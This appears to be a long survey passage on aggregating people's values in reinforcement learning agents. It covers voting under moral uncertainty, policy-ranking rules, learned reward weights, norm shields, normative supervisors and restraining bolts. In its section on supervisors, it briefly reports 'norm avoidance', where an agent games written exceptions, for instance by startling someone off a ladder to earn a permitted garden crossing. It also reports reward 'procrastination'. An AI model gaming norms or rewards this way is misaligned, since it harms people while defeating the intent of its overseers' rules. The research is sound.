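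Lehman and Ecoffet's slides for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* include an example of such a vote. A theory with 20% credence votes 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, which uses 3 of its remaining budget of 3.5. A theory with 80% credence votes −0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for switching, which uses 1.5. Weighted by credence, the totals are −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches.

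Each program learns by trial and error to vote in the way that best serves its own theory. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no program could do better by changing only its own votes.

This tactical freedom causes two problems. The first is that the outcome can be insensitive to the stakes. The classic trolley problem has only one decision, so a program gains nothing by saving any of its budget, and the theory with the higher credence wins whether the trolley threatens two people or ten. Ecoffet and Lehman also tested episodes with two trolley problems, without revealing in advance how many people the second would threaten. The programs learned to save some of their budget when the first trolley threatened few people, which made the first decision somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

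The second problem is a failure to compromise. In the "double" trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert to two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is 10, diverting the trolley avoids both most of the harm and the act that is worst under deontology. Under Nash voting, the agent never chose this option, apart from minor artefacts. The program with the higher credence could always force its preferred option, so it gained nothing by compromising. Compromises appeared only when the programs were trained without information about which theory they would face.

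### Voting by variance

The second method, variance voting, removes the tactics by calculating each theory's votes from its values. If there are k actions and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over them, theory i's vote is

Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where

σᵢ² = average over states of [ (1/k) Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))² ]

The sum is over actions, and the average is over the states the agent encounters. The agent takes the action with the highest Σ CᵢVᵢ(s, a). Dividing by σᵢ cancels the theory's scale, so a deontological score of −10 has the same effect as −1. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that Nash voting would produce the same votes if each program had to vote in proportion to its theory's real preferences, a vote's cost were the square of its size, and the sequence of states were fixed.

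Under variance voting, the agent responded to the stakes in the classic problem and found the compromise in the double one. A simplified calculation gives the approximate boundaries between its choices, treating each problem as a single choice and assuming that X varies evenly from 1 to 10, as it did in training. With equal credences, the agent flips the switch in the classic problem once X passes about 6. When X is 10, a credence of 37% in utilitarianism is enough for it to do so. In the double problem with X at 10, the agent chooses the compromise for any credence in utilitarianism between about 14% and 80%.

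The sensitivity to stakes comes from averaging the variance over many values of X. If X were the same in every episode, each theory's two votes in the classic problem would always be 1 and −1, and the theory with the higher credence would win again.

A different weakness of variance voting is that an option that every theory rejects can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose this action, but in many cases adding it made the agent stop flipping the switch. Doomsday increases the variance of the utilitarian values far more than that of the deontological ones, so the utilitarian vote on the other two actions shrinks. On the same simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to flip the switch at X = 10 rises from 37% to 78%. Deleting options that every theory rejects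 would solve this case, but it would not help if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured doomsday.

This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Variance voting satisfies Pareto optimality, so by the theorem it must sometimes violate independence. The doomsday option did not affect Nash voting, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting satisfies independence but not Pareto optimality.

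The formulas are better evidence for these properties than the experiments. Each result comes from one training run in a small grid with two theories. Training was often unstable, especially for Nash voting, and in those cases the researchers showed the results they judged closest to the equilibrium. They also constructed an example in which variance voting can never settle, because taking either action changes the variances in favour of the other.

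### If the shares belong to people

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a designer could set the credences by surveying the people affected. The formulas would stay the same, with Cᵢ as the share of voters who hold view i, or 1/n for each of n individual voters. The agent can train on many sets of credences, so a new survey wouldn't require retraining.

The interpretation would change, however. A credence is a belief that a theory is correct, so new arguments or evidence can justify revising it. On the procedural reading, a voter's share is an entitlement, and it doesn't shrink because the designer finds the voter's view implausible. In the model in *Accounting for Context* (2026), for example, credences depend on the situation, and when some feature of the context lowers a theory's credence, the lost credence may go to theories that the feature doesn't affect. That could be reasonable for beliefs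 about theories, but applied to people, it would move votes from some residents to others according to circumstances that the designer had picked.

People can also misreport their values, whereas the designer calculates a theory's values directly. Under variance voting, multiplying all of one's scores by 100 gains nothing, but other lies still work. A voter who pretended not to mind doomsday would have a smaller variance and therefore more influence over the switch. Nash voting is designed to allow tactical voting, and in a one-off decision between two blocs, a bloc with 51% of the voters would get everything it wanted.

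In Feffer and colleagues' model, choosing one voter at random was a possible way to protect minorities, but it is dangerous for an agent that acts repeatedly. If one voter in a thousand favours a catastrophic action and the agent draws a new voter at each step, it has about a 63% chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps.

### Ranking whole policies

Alamdari and colleagues have people vote once, on the policy. The voters share an environment, but each has their own reward function. In principle, a designer could rank all the policies by their return for each voter, then apply an ordinary voting rule. But an environment with 243 states and 6 actions has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in a given state.

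They avoid counting policies by representing each one as its state–action frequencies, the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. A voter's average return is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the voter's reward for that state and action. The achievable sets of frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and every point in it corresponds to a policy. A policy's rank for a voter is the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies the voter likes no better, so a policy with a rank of 0.9 is at least as good for that voter as 90% of the alternatives. Ranks depend only on the order of preference, so rescaling a voter's reward doesn't affect them.

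In the garden example, suppose that the only choice is between the garden and the road. The shape is then a line from 0 to 1, where each point is the share of deliveries that go through the garden. Three residents want as many crossings as possible and two want as few as possible. Four rules give different answers:

| Rule | What it looks for | Deliveries through the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at 0.9 | The most voters who give the policy a rank of at least 0.9 | At least 90% |
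| Borda count | The highest total of the voters' ranks | 100% |
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no group can block | 60% |
| Max-quantile fairness | The highest rank for the least satisfied voter | 50% |

In the veto core, a group with a given share of the voters can veto the same share of the alternatives. The two opponents, who are 40% of the voters, can block a policy if they both prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it, so they can block any policy that crosses more than 60% of the time. The three supporters can likewise block any policy that crosses less than 60% of the time.

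Sharing out crossings like this is natural if the residents are competing for something, such as the robot's time, but it is an odd response to a moral objection. A resident who thinks it wrong to enter the garden without consent may not regard four avoided crossings in ten as a fair share.

Volume also depends on how the designer describes the options. Suppose the map records the two sides of the road as separate routes. The line then becomes a triangle, with more of its volume near the road. As a result, the max-quantile policy sends only about 29% of deliveries through the garden instead of 50%, even though no resident has changed their mind.

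### Guarantees, costs and a test

Both fairness rules come with guarantees. The veto core always contains a policy, apart from an arbitrarily small tolerance. There is also always a policy that every voter ranks at 1/e (about 0.37) or higher, however many voters there are and however much they disagree. The exact guarantee is

q = (1 − 1/ℓ)^(ℓ−1)

where ℓ is the number of states times the number of actions. For the garden's one state and two actions, q is 0.5. No better guarantee is possible in general, because ℓ voters could each want a different one of ℓ actions.

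The proof uses the centre of the shape, a policy that ignores the voters' preferences. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the highest rank that every voter can give to the same policy, which may be far above 0.37. A policy that every voter ranks at q or higher also has at least q times the highest possible Borda score.

Finding these policies takes a reasonable amount of computation if the program can estimate volumes. Under approval voting, some policy has everyone's approval and is easy to find at thresholds up to 1/e, but above 7/8 the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. If voters approve only of their best policy, even finding a good approximation is hard. The complexity of the Borda rule is unknown. In practice, standard optimisation software handled every rule in under ten minutes for 243 states, 6 actions and 10 voters, after up to two hours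 of sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the ranks. The researchers say that the method needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of voters, states or actions. It also needs a complete model of the environment.

They tested the rules in environments where an inspector can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Warehouses that go unvisited tend to become risky and then have an incident. Each simulated voter cares about certain warehouses and scores incidents on a randomly chosen scale. The table gives averages over 10 sets of environments and voters, with each voter's return rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well. The geometric mean is low if anyone does very badly.

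| Rule | Gini, 5 voters | Geometric mean, 5 voters | Gini, 10 voters | Geometric mean, 10 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off voter first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval at 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

When five voters each cared about a different warehouse, adding their rewards left one of them nearly ignored. But the first two rules used the raw rewards, whose scales were arbitrary. No rule in the comparison added the rewards after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, so the test shows the harm from mismatched scales but not how much of it this simple rescaling would fix.

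The geometric mean can also be the rule itself, since multiplying one voter's returns by a constant doesn't change which policy has the highest mean. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses it to write a collective statement, where each action adds a fragment of text. In a test with artificial voters, no group could block the resulting policy, but groups could easily block the policy with the highest total.

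### Asking which trade-off people want

A third approach keeps the rewards separate but learns how to weight them. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer one reward function from each demonstrator's behaviour. Each function is divided by the return earned by an imitator of that demonstrator, which puts the rewards on roughly similar scales. The second stage finds a list of weights, w, for combining them.

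The program doesn't commit to one list. It starts with all non-negative weights up to a fixed total size as equally likely and then repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent for a while on the average of the weighted rewards.
2. Show a person two of the agent's recent episodes and ask which is better.
3. Make weights that would have predicted the answer more likely, and the others less likely.

The prediction uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with an episode's total weighted reward as its score. Suppose there are two rewards, for speed and privacy, whose weights add to 1. One episode scores 1 for speed and 0 for privacy, and the other scores the reverse. If the person prefers the second, the average weight on privacy rises from 0.50 to about 0.58. The program looks for pairs where either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining weights.

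In the "emergency" test, an agent has 75 steps in a burning building with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. Its task reward counts only time at the extinguisher. The second reward came from 50 demonstrations by a program that rescued people. An automatic rule then chose between episodes by the number of people saved, using time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 of these comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained with a standard method, which fits a single reward model to comparisons, saved 5.62 people after 1,000 comparisons but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. The test isn't entirely even, because the standard method had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward.

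The "delivery" test had 12 parcels to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. One demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. With 25 questions per run, the agent learned to match a wide range of target mixtures of delivering, helping and cleaning. It broke more vases when the target favoured deliveries, because the delivery reward had no penalty for breaking them.

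Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and had the questioner always prefer the episode with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both learned rewards discouraged breaking them and the weights can't be negative. This keeps a malicious questioner from overriding norms that all the demonstrators share, but it would also keep a well-meaning questioner from correcting a bad habit that they all shared.

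The method combines several people's demonstrations, but one person answers the questions and so decides the trade-off between them. The researchers didn't test the obvious extension of putting each question to a vote. As with any fixed weighted sum, no choice of weights would make the route along the garden's edge the best one.

The consistency of the answers may matter too. Replacing 10% of them with random ones made the agent's behaviour match the target much less closely. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this changes about one answer in 20. People in the kidney study were less consistent than that on controversial pairs. All the demonstrations and answers in these tests came from programs, so nobody has measured how well the method works with people.

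### When every step has majority support

Voting at each step can lead to a course of action that no voter wanted. Suppose that the robot's round includes three possible shortcuts. Each resident gains 1 point from two of them but strongly objects to the third, at a cost of 3 points:

| Resident | Courtyard | Alley | Churchyard | All three shortcuts | No shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
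| 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If the residents vote on each shortcut as the robot reaches it, each shortcut wins by 2 to 1 and the robot takes all three, even though every resident would rather it took none.

The votes come from an example by Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003) in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*. They prove that a rule that treats voters alike and decides each proposal separately in the same way cannot always avoid such outcomes if there are three or more proposals or an even number of voters. Majority voting always avoids them if there are two proposals and an odd number of voters. It also avoids them if each voter cares equally about every proposal, because it then minimises the total number of disagreements between the result and the voters' choices.

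Even then, most voters can be outvoted on most of the decisions. Suppose that two of the five residents want all three shortcuts, and the other three each want only one, a different one for each. Every shortcut passes by 3 votes to 2, but those three residents each disagree with two of the three decisions and would rather have no shortcuts than all three. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) calls this Anscombe's paradox.

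A vote on whole plans can avoid the first outcome. The three shortcuts allow eight possible plans. If the residents rank them by total points, with tied plans sharing their Borda points, taking no shortcuts wins with 12 and taking all three comes last with 9. Pairwise majority votes would not produce a winner, because they form a cycle in which taking all three beats taking only the courtyard and alley, which beats taking only the courtyard, which beats taking none, which beats taking all three.

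Stepwise voting leads to the worse outcome in this example because each step counts only how many people prefer each action. It can also reach the better outcome if votes reflect how strongly people feel. Under variance voting with equal shares, the single strong objection would outweigh the two mild preferences at each shortcut, so the robot would take none of them.

A separate problem arises when an early step is worthwhile only if a later one follows. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push him. The lie doesn't matter in itself under utilitarianism, while under deontology it is wrong but pushing is much worse. Ordinary Q-learning estimates each theory's values as if that theory alone would choose the next action. The utilitarian estimate for lying therefore includes the people a push would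 save, and lying often wins the first vote. Deontology then wins the second, so the agent doesn't push. It has lied without saving anyone, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism.

The remedy is to estimate values from the action that the agent will really take next, a′. The learning target becomes

Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′)

where γᵢ is the theory's discount factor. With this change, the agent lied without pushing only in rare cases, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to unstable training.

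Human voters can look ahead too, but foresight doesn't always help them. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) studies people who vote on one issue after another, know each other's preferences and anticipate the later votes. In one example, a resident who wants both a swimming pool and a tennis court votes against the pool because building it would turn the majority against the court. With ten yes-or-no issues and at least 201 voters, the chosen plan can be among the bottom seven of the 1,024 possible plans in every voter's ranking, and all voters can prefer the same 969 plans to it. The researchers constructed this worst case, and they show that some such paradoxes disappear if each voter's preference on one issue doesn't depend on the outcomes of the others. *A problem with referendums* is more favourable to sequential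 voting. It finds that voting in sequence never selects a plan that everyone ranks last.

*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) shows that using a formula to combine preferences at each step produces one fixed cost for every state and action, so standard planning methods can find the best policy. But combining preferences this way can be less fair over time. Suppose that a robot can help only one of two residents each day, and the formula scores each day by the resident who gets less. Every day scores 0 whatever the robot does, so always helping the same resident scores as well as taking turns. Taking turns would score higher if the formula were applied to each resident's total for the month.

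## Shields, normative supervisors and restraining bolts

If the residents can agree on a norm in words, the robot doesn't have to learn it from their verdicts. The designer can write F(cross | no consent) into a separate component that enforces it, either by removing forbidden actions before the robot can take them or by imposing penalties while the robot trains. Four designs cover most of this work:

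| Design | Where it acts | What it must know | What it guarantees | If no action complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Before each action | Where each action could lead | No violations, or a low enough chance of one | It has no safe action to offer |
| Normative supervisor | Before each action | The relevant facts about the present state | A compliant action now, if there is one | It picks the least bad action |
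| Norm-guided learning | In the reward | The same facts, during training | The fewest steps with a violation, with later steps counting for less | It breaks ties by the number of norms broken |
| Ordered restraining bolt | In the reward | The same facts, plus a model for calculating the penalties | The fewest violations of the top-ranked norm, then of the next | It follows the ranking |

### Shields

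The designer of a shield needs a simplified model of the environment and a specification, written in linear temporal logic, of what must always, never or eventually happen. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) explains that a program uses these to work out in advance which actions to remove, so that the agent either never enters an unsafe state or enters one with at most a set probability.

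The calculation can run backwards from the violation. Suppose a one-way lane leads from the road only to the garden gate. The program marks the garden as unsafe. It then marks every position from which all the available actions lead to a marked position, and repeats this until there is nothing new to mark. The lane is one of the positions it marks. When the robot reaches the turning, the shield removes the option of entering the lane, even though driving down it breaks no norm.

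If the depot is marked, no shield can keep the robot safe. This would happen if the specification required a delivery by dark and banned the robot from the garden, but roadworks had closed the road. A designer could then accept a small probability of a violation, but that only helps if violations happen by chance.

A norm also differs from a safety specification because someone who breaks a norm can still have duties afterwards. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, point out that no formula of linear temporal logic faithfully expresses an obligation. For example, a shield against trespass gives a robot no guidance about telling the owner once it has entered a garden without permission.

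### A supervisor that reasons about norms

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attach a reasoning module to an agent that has already learned its task. At every step:

1. The module translates the agent's state into facts and the written norms into logical rules.
2. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives what is obligatory and what is forbidden.
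3. The module removes the forbidden actions.
4. The agent takes whichever remaining action has the highest Q estimate.

The rules belong to defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. A strict rule has no exceptions, a defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it, and a defeater can only block a conclusion. The garden might need one of each:

- Strict: map position (3, 4) counts as the garden.
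- Defeasible: without consent, the robot must not enter the garden.
- Defeater: if someone in the garden needs help, the robot may enter.

Whoever writes the norms can also rank one rule above another. A prohibition holds if a rule for it applies and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a higher-ranked one. The ban on entering therefore holds unless somebody needs help, in which case the defeater blocks it and entering stays on the list of permitted actions. The time needed to work out which prohibitions hold grows linearly with the size of the rule set.

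If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates. It picks the action with the highest score and leaves ties to the agent's policy. In an earlier example, majority votes required the robot to deliver today, keep off the garden and keep off the road. Going by garden, going by road and waiting each satisfy two of these norms and break one, so they tie on a simple count. The policy then chooses the garden, which has the highest return. The count also ignores severity, so driving through a playground counts the same as driving over an empty lawn.

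The supervisor needs no model of the future, and a change to the norms takes effect without retraining. It also saves a report of each violation. Neufeld and colleagues used these reports in the arcade game Pac-Man, with a norm against eating ghosts, to find four places in the maze where the agent could be unable to comply. They added a norm that kept it away from those places.

The supervisor's weakness is that it considers only the present step. It would let the robot into the one-way lane, because the lane is legal, and the robot would then have to enter the garden or reverse illegally. Neufeld gives the same example with a car and a private road, and adds that correcting a finished policy step by step can also hurt its performance on the task.

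The original supervisor also handled some duties badly, because it removed an action only if it could prove that the action was forbidden. Suppose the robot must notify the owner, and either ringing the bell or sending a message counts as notifying. Translating this for the original supervisor would make both actions obligatory. Since the robot can do only one thing at a time, the duty to do each action would forbid the other action. Neufeld's revised version finds a violation when it can prove that something is obligatory but can't prove that it holds, so both the bell and the message are acceptable.

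### Penalties from the same module

In norm-guided reinforcement learning, the supervisor checks each action while the agent is still training. An action that breaks any norm earns −1 on a reward signal separate from the task reward, and the agent learns a Q estimate for each signal. In Neufeld's version, it chooses an action in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the highest estimate for compliance.
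2. Of these, keep the ones that break the fewest norms immediately.
3. Of these, take the one with the highest estimate for the task.

The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because no task reward can outweigh the first step. The robot also learns to avoid the lane, since entering it leads to a later violation. A designer can also keep the supervisor running after training, so that it acts both through the reward and before each action.

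Neufeld added the second step. Without it, an agent in the travelling merchant game fought off bandits in a dangerous area, although a contrary-to-duty norm required it to surrender its goods. The agent had already broken one norm by being in the area, so either action scored −1, and fighting was more profitable. Counting the broken norms made the agent surrender its goods.

Neufeld proves that this method minimises the expected number of steps with a violation, with later steps discounted. The paper's conclusion describes the result as minimising the number of violations, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. A step that breaks five norms receives the same −1 penalty as a step that breaks one, so, discounting aside, the agent would break five norms at once rather than one norm on each of two occasions.

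The agent may also break a norm deliberately. On one map, the merchant entered a dangerous area that it could have avoided, because avoiding it would have forced the merchant through two others later. Discounting can reverse this choice. If γ is 0.9 and the two later violations are 8 and 10 steps away, they count as 0.43 and 0.35. Their total of 0.78 is less than the 1 for an immediate violation, so the agent would choose the two later violations. Many people would also object to the deliberate violation, since they don't think a robot may break a norm now in order to break it less later.

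Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld calculates the number of violations in advance for every combination of relevant facts and actions. Building this table took 484 milliseconds, and it cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from about 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds. However, the number of combinations doubles with each new fact, so 20 yes-or-no facts would produce more than a million. The logic also cannot represent deadlines.

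### Why restraining bolts punish violations

Restraining bolts are named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. They use temporal logic, so they can handle deadlines. In the original version, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, each formula has a reward that the agent earns by satisfying it.

Conditional norms make this risky, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the robot earns 1.5 at every step where it satisfies "if you have trespassed, tell the owner". A robot that never trespasses always satisfies this norm. Each step costs 1, so it gains 0.5 per step by driving around and never delivering anything. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) calls this procrastination and reports that in some environments, every choice of rewards leads the agent either to ignore the norm or to procrastinate.

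The normative version therefore punishes violations. Each formula describes how the agent can break a norm. In the table, β is the condition that triggers the duty, α is what the duty requires and δ is the deadline. The symbol ♢ means "at some point", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and U means "until".

| Duty | Formula for a violation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do α whenever β holds | ♢(β ∧ ¬α) | The robot is in the garden without consent |
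| Achieve α before δ | ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | The robot has trespassed and still hasn't told the owner when night falls |
| Maintain α until δ | ♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | Someone has sown a lawn, and the robot drives on it before the grass has grown |

As in the method described earlier, a small automaton tracks each norm and becomes part of the agent's state. After a violation, it resets to detect the next one. For a duty to maintain something, the automaton returns to its previous state, so every further step on the new lawn counts as another violation.

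### Ranking the norms

The designer of a normative restraining bolt still had to find the penalties by trial and error. In the ordered version, Neufeld and colleagues ask for a ranking of the norms and calculate the penalties from it. They treat each norm as a separate objective in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL).

The target is a lexicographic ordering of objectives, with one level for each norm and the task reward last. At each norm's level, the policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of that norm from every state. A policy that meets this target is called a prioritised compliance policy.

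The paper proves three main results:

- If every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the violations of every norm simultaneously, and no ranking is needed.
- Given a ranking, a prioritised compliance policy always exists, even when norms conflict.
- With the calculated penalties, any policy that maximises the task return minus the penalties is a prioritised compliance policy.

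The first result fails if the robot faces a dilemma, such as a closed road that forces it to choose between trespassing and missing a delivery. The ranking settles such cases. All three results assume that the agent finds the optimal policy. As with norm-guided learning, an early violation counts more than a late one.

An algorithm first computes the convex hull, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did for a single ethical weight. It then uses linear programming to find the penalties r₁, …, r_N with the smallest total that make the prioritised compliance policy score higher than every other policy on the hull.

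A higher-ranked norm doesn't necessarily need a larger penalty. Suppose delivering today ranks above keeping out of gardens. The best shortcut on the robot's map gains 10 over the legal route, so the garden ban needs a penalty just above 10. One day the road to the original customer is closed. Delivering through the garden brings a task reward of 6 minus the penalty of about 10, for a total of about −4, while staying at the depot brings 0. A penalty just above 4 for a missed delivery is then enough to make the robot deliver. It can be smaller than the garden penalty because the task reward already favours delivering.

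The paper's main experiment shows the same pattern. The merchant agent's top-ranked duty was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas, but every route to the market passed through at least one such area. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. With only the ban on dangerous areas, the agent circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the unavoidable first dangerous area but went around the second, even though the route through the second offered more goods to sell.

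Another experiment reused the ban on danger and the contrary-to-duty norm about surrendering goods. The calculated penalties, 2.9 and 67.7, produced the same behaviour as those found earlier by trial and error. These experiments used one small map and two norms at a time, so the general claims depend on the proofs.

### Changing the norms and scaling up

Because the agent keeps a separate Q estimate for each norm, the designer can suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero. This may require solving the linear programme again, but not recomputing the hull. In the third experiment, the merchant was forbidden to take wood from trees, with a penalty of 88.1 for doing so. After 15 steps, it was permitted to take wood when it was carrying none, with a reward of 88.1 that cancelled the penalty. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban again.

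That test was fairly easy, because taking wood brings an immediate reward. The Q estimates are based on the agent later acting as it did under the old norms, so they can omit a benefit that takes several steps to reach. Suppose the robot trained with a penalty of 5 for every step in the garden, and the owner then consents to all crossings. Under the old policy, the robot would turn back after one step into the garden and use the road. The task estimate for entering is therefore −1 − 1 + 2 = 0, which is below the road's 2. The robot would stay on the road until retrained, even though the shortcut is now legal and brings 6.

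Calculating the penalties also takes a lot of time and memory. For the main experiment, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The number of policies on the hull can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. The agent can learn without a model of its environment, but computing the hull this way requires the transition probabilities.

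Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, avoid the calculation by searching for penalties. They also relax the strict ranking, which could keep a self-driving car in its garage for ever, like the robot that never left the depot. Neural networks replace the table of Q estimates, and each candidate policy gets the score

(average return / highest possible return) + Σ b^w(i) × (share of possible violations of norm i that the agent avoids)

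Here w(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and b sets how strict the ranking is. With b = 10 and ranks of 2 and 1, the norms have weights of 100 and 10. A policy that does 2 percentage points worse on the higher-ranked norm but 40 points better on the other loses 2 and gains 4, so it scores higher. With b = 100, it would lose 200 and gain 40, so it would score lower.

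The search tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and trained five agents on each combination. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a search with runs of that length would take roughly 2,500 core-hours. The search can handle larger environments than the exact method, but the theorem no longer applies, because the search can only find the best of the policies it trains. When Neufeld and colleagues ran the search on the merchant game, it found different penalties from the exact method but produced the same behaviour.

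All of these methods, including the ones that learn, depend on accurate information. If a robot's map puts a garden fence in the wrong place, a ban on trespassing will protect the wrong ground even if it is perfectly enforced.

### Supervisors that judge, argue or learn

In some designs, the supervisor decides which considerations apply. AJAR combines the judging programs' scores for different moral values into a single number, which can hide a conflict. If the designer averages the scores, an act that scores −1 for privacy and +1 for helpfulness gets a 0, the same as an act that affects neither.

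Alcaraz builds on AJAR, norm-guided learning and an architecture called Jiminy, which uses arguments from stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police to work out what an agent may do. In his pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, advisers representing the stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the current context. A symbolic reasoning engine settles the argument, and the agent learns to act accordingly through reinforcement learning.

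An argument fails if it faces an unanswered objection. In the garden, the ban on crossing faces the objection that someone there needs help. If a paramedic is already with them, that answers the objection and the ban applies again. The engine can therefore handle exceptions to exceptions and show which argument decided the outcome. Writing all these reasons by hand would limit the method, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts them from the advisers' decisions.

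Alcaraz describes a danger he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms much as agents exploit flaws in a reward. If the robot may cross the garden whenever someone there needs help, it could learn to startle the owner off a ladder, and each step would follow the written exception. He tests ways to prevent this in situations that include both exceptions the agent causes and exceptions that arise from outside. Any method that allows exceptions carries this risk, including one that permits the merchant to take wood.

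Dargasz's delivery agent has a shield that changes with experience. Its reasoning unit holds a list of reasons, such as "someone in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue", and an order of priority for when they conflict. The unit uses these to work out what the agent must do in its current state, and the shield removes actions that don't conform to that duty. If the agent acts wrongly, the human moral judge identifies the duty it neglected and the fact that created the duty. The agent then adds that reason to its list or moves it up the order.

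The designer doesn't need a complete set of norms at the start, and each correction covers every later case in which the same reason applies. But the guarantee is weaker than an ordinary shield's, because the agent acts only on the reasons it has learned so far. Somebody may drown before it learns that it has a reason to rescue people. The method also makes one person or group responsible for every correction.

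### Who supplies the norms

A common objection to all these methods is that enforcing a norm does not justify it. Alcaraz himself asks, "Where would the norms in question come from?" In the merchant and Pac-Man experiments, the researchers wrote the norms. A company that did the same for its delivery robots would be choosing rules for people who never agreed to them, and a perfect supervisor would make those rules harder to escape.

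One reply is to set the norms by vote and have a supervisor enforce them. The residents could vote on the ban, its exceptions and which norm takes priority. The designer would then write the results into the supervisor instead of training a classifier on verdicts about individual gardens. If the owner complained about a crossing, the company could use the violation report to show which norm the robot had broken, or point to the exception that had allowed it. After a new vote, the company could change the supervisor's rules the same day.

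Such a vote would still need a rule for combining the residents' answers, and the enforcing software might not reveal a contradiction in the result. In the discursive dilemma, majorities held that the garden was private, that the robot must not cross private ground and that it could cross the garden. If a designer entered the second judgement as a defeasible rule and the third as a permission, with neither ranked above the other, the permission would block the ban. The supervisor would then find no violation and let the robot cross without flagging the contradiction.

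Ordered restraining bolts also require a complete ranking of the norms, but the residents' priorities may form a Condorcet cycle. Any ranking the designer chooses would then overrule a majority on at least one pair of norms.

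## Learned and enforced norms on the same tasks

To compare voting with enforcement directly, researchers would need two agents on the same task. One would learn from the combined votes of many people, and a shield or supervisor would hold the other to a norm that the same people had agreed on. Three groups of experiments each test several methods on the same task. The tasks are a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, a survival game called Craftax, and a collection of trolley problems called MoralityGym. None of these experiments trains an agent on people's votes, so they are only indirect evidence. But they compare norms learned from examples with norms that researchers wrote down, and they measure how much compliance reduces performance.

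### Vegan Pac-Man

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pellet scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for extra points. In the version researchers call "vegan", Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task, and *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) gave a shorter account. The maze has 97 dots, two ghosts and two power pellets. The agent gains 10 points for eating a dot, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for finishing the maze. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 if a ghost catches it. The score can't exceed 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts, so breaking the norm is worth up to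 800 points.

Nobody tells the agent the norm. It has to infer the norm from examples, in four steps:

1. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function that fits 100 games by players who avoid eating ghosts.
2. The agent learns a "constraint policy" that maximises this reward.
3. Separately, it learns a "game policy" that maximises the ordinary score.
4. A program called the orchestrator chooses which of the two policies makes each move.

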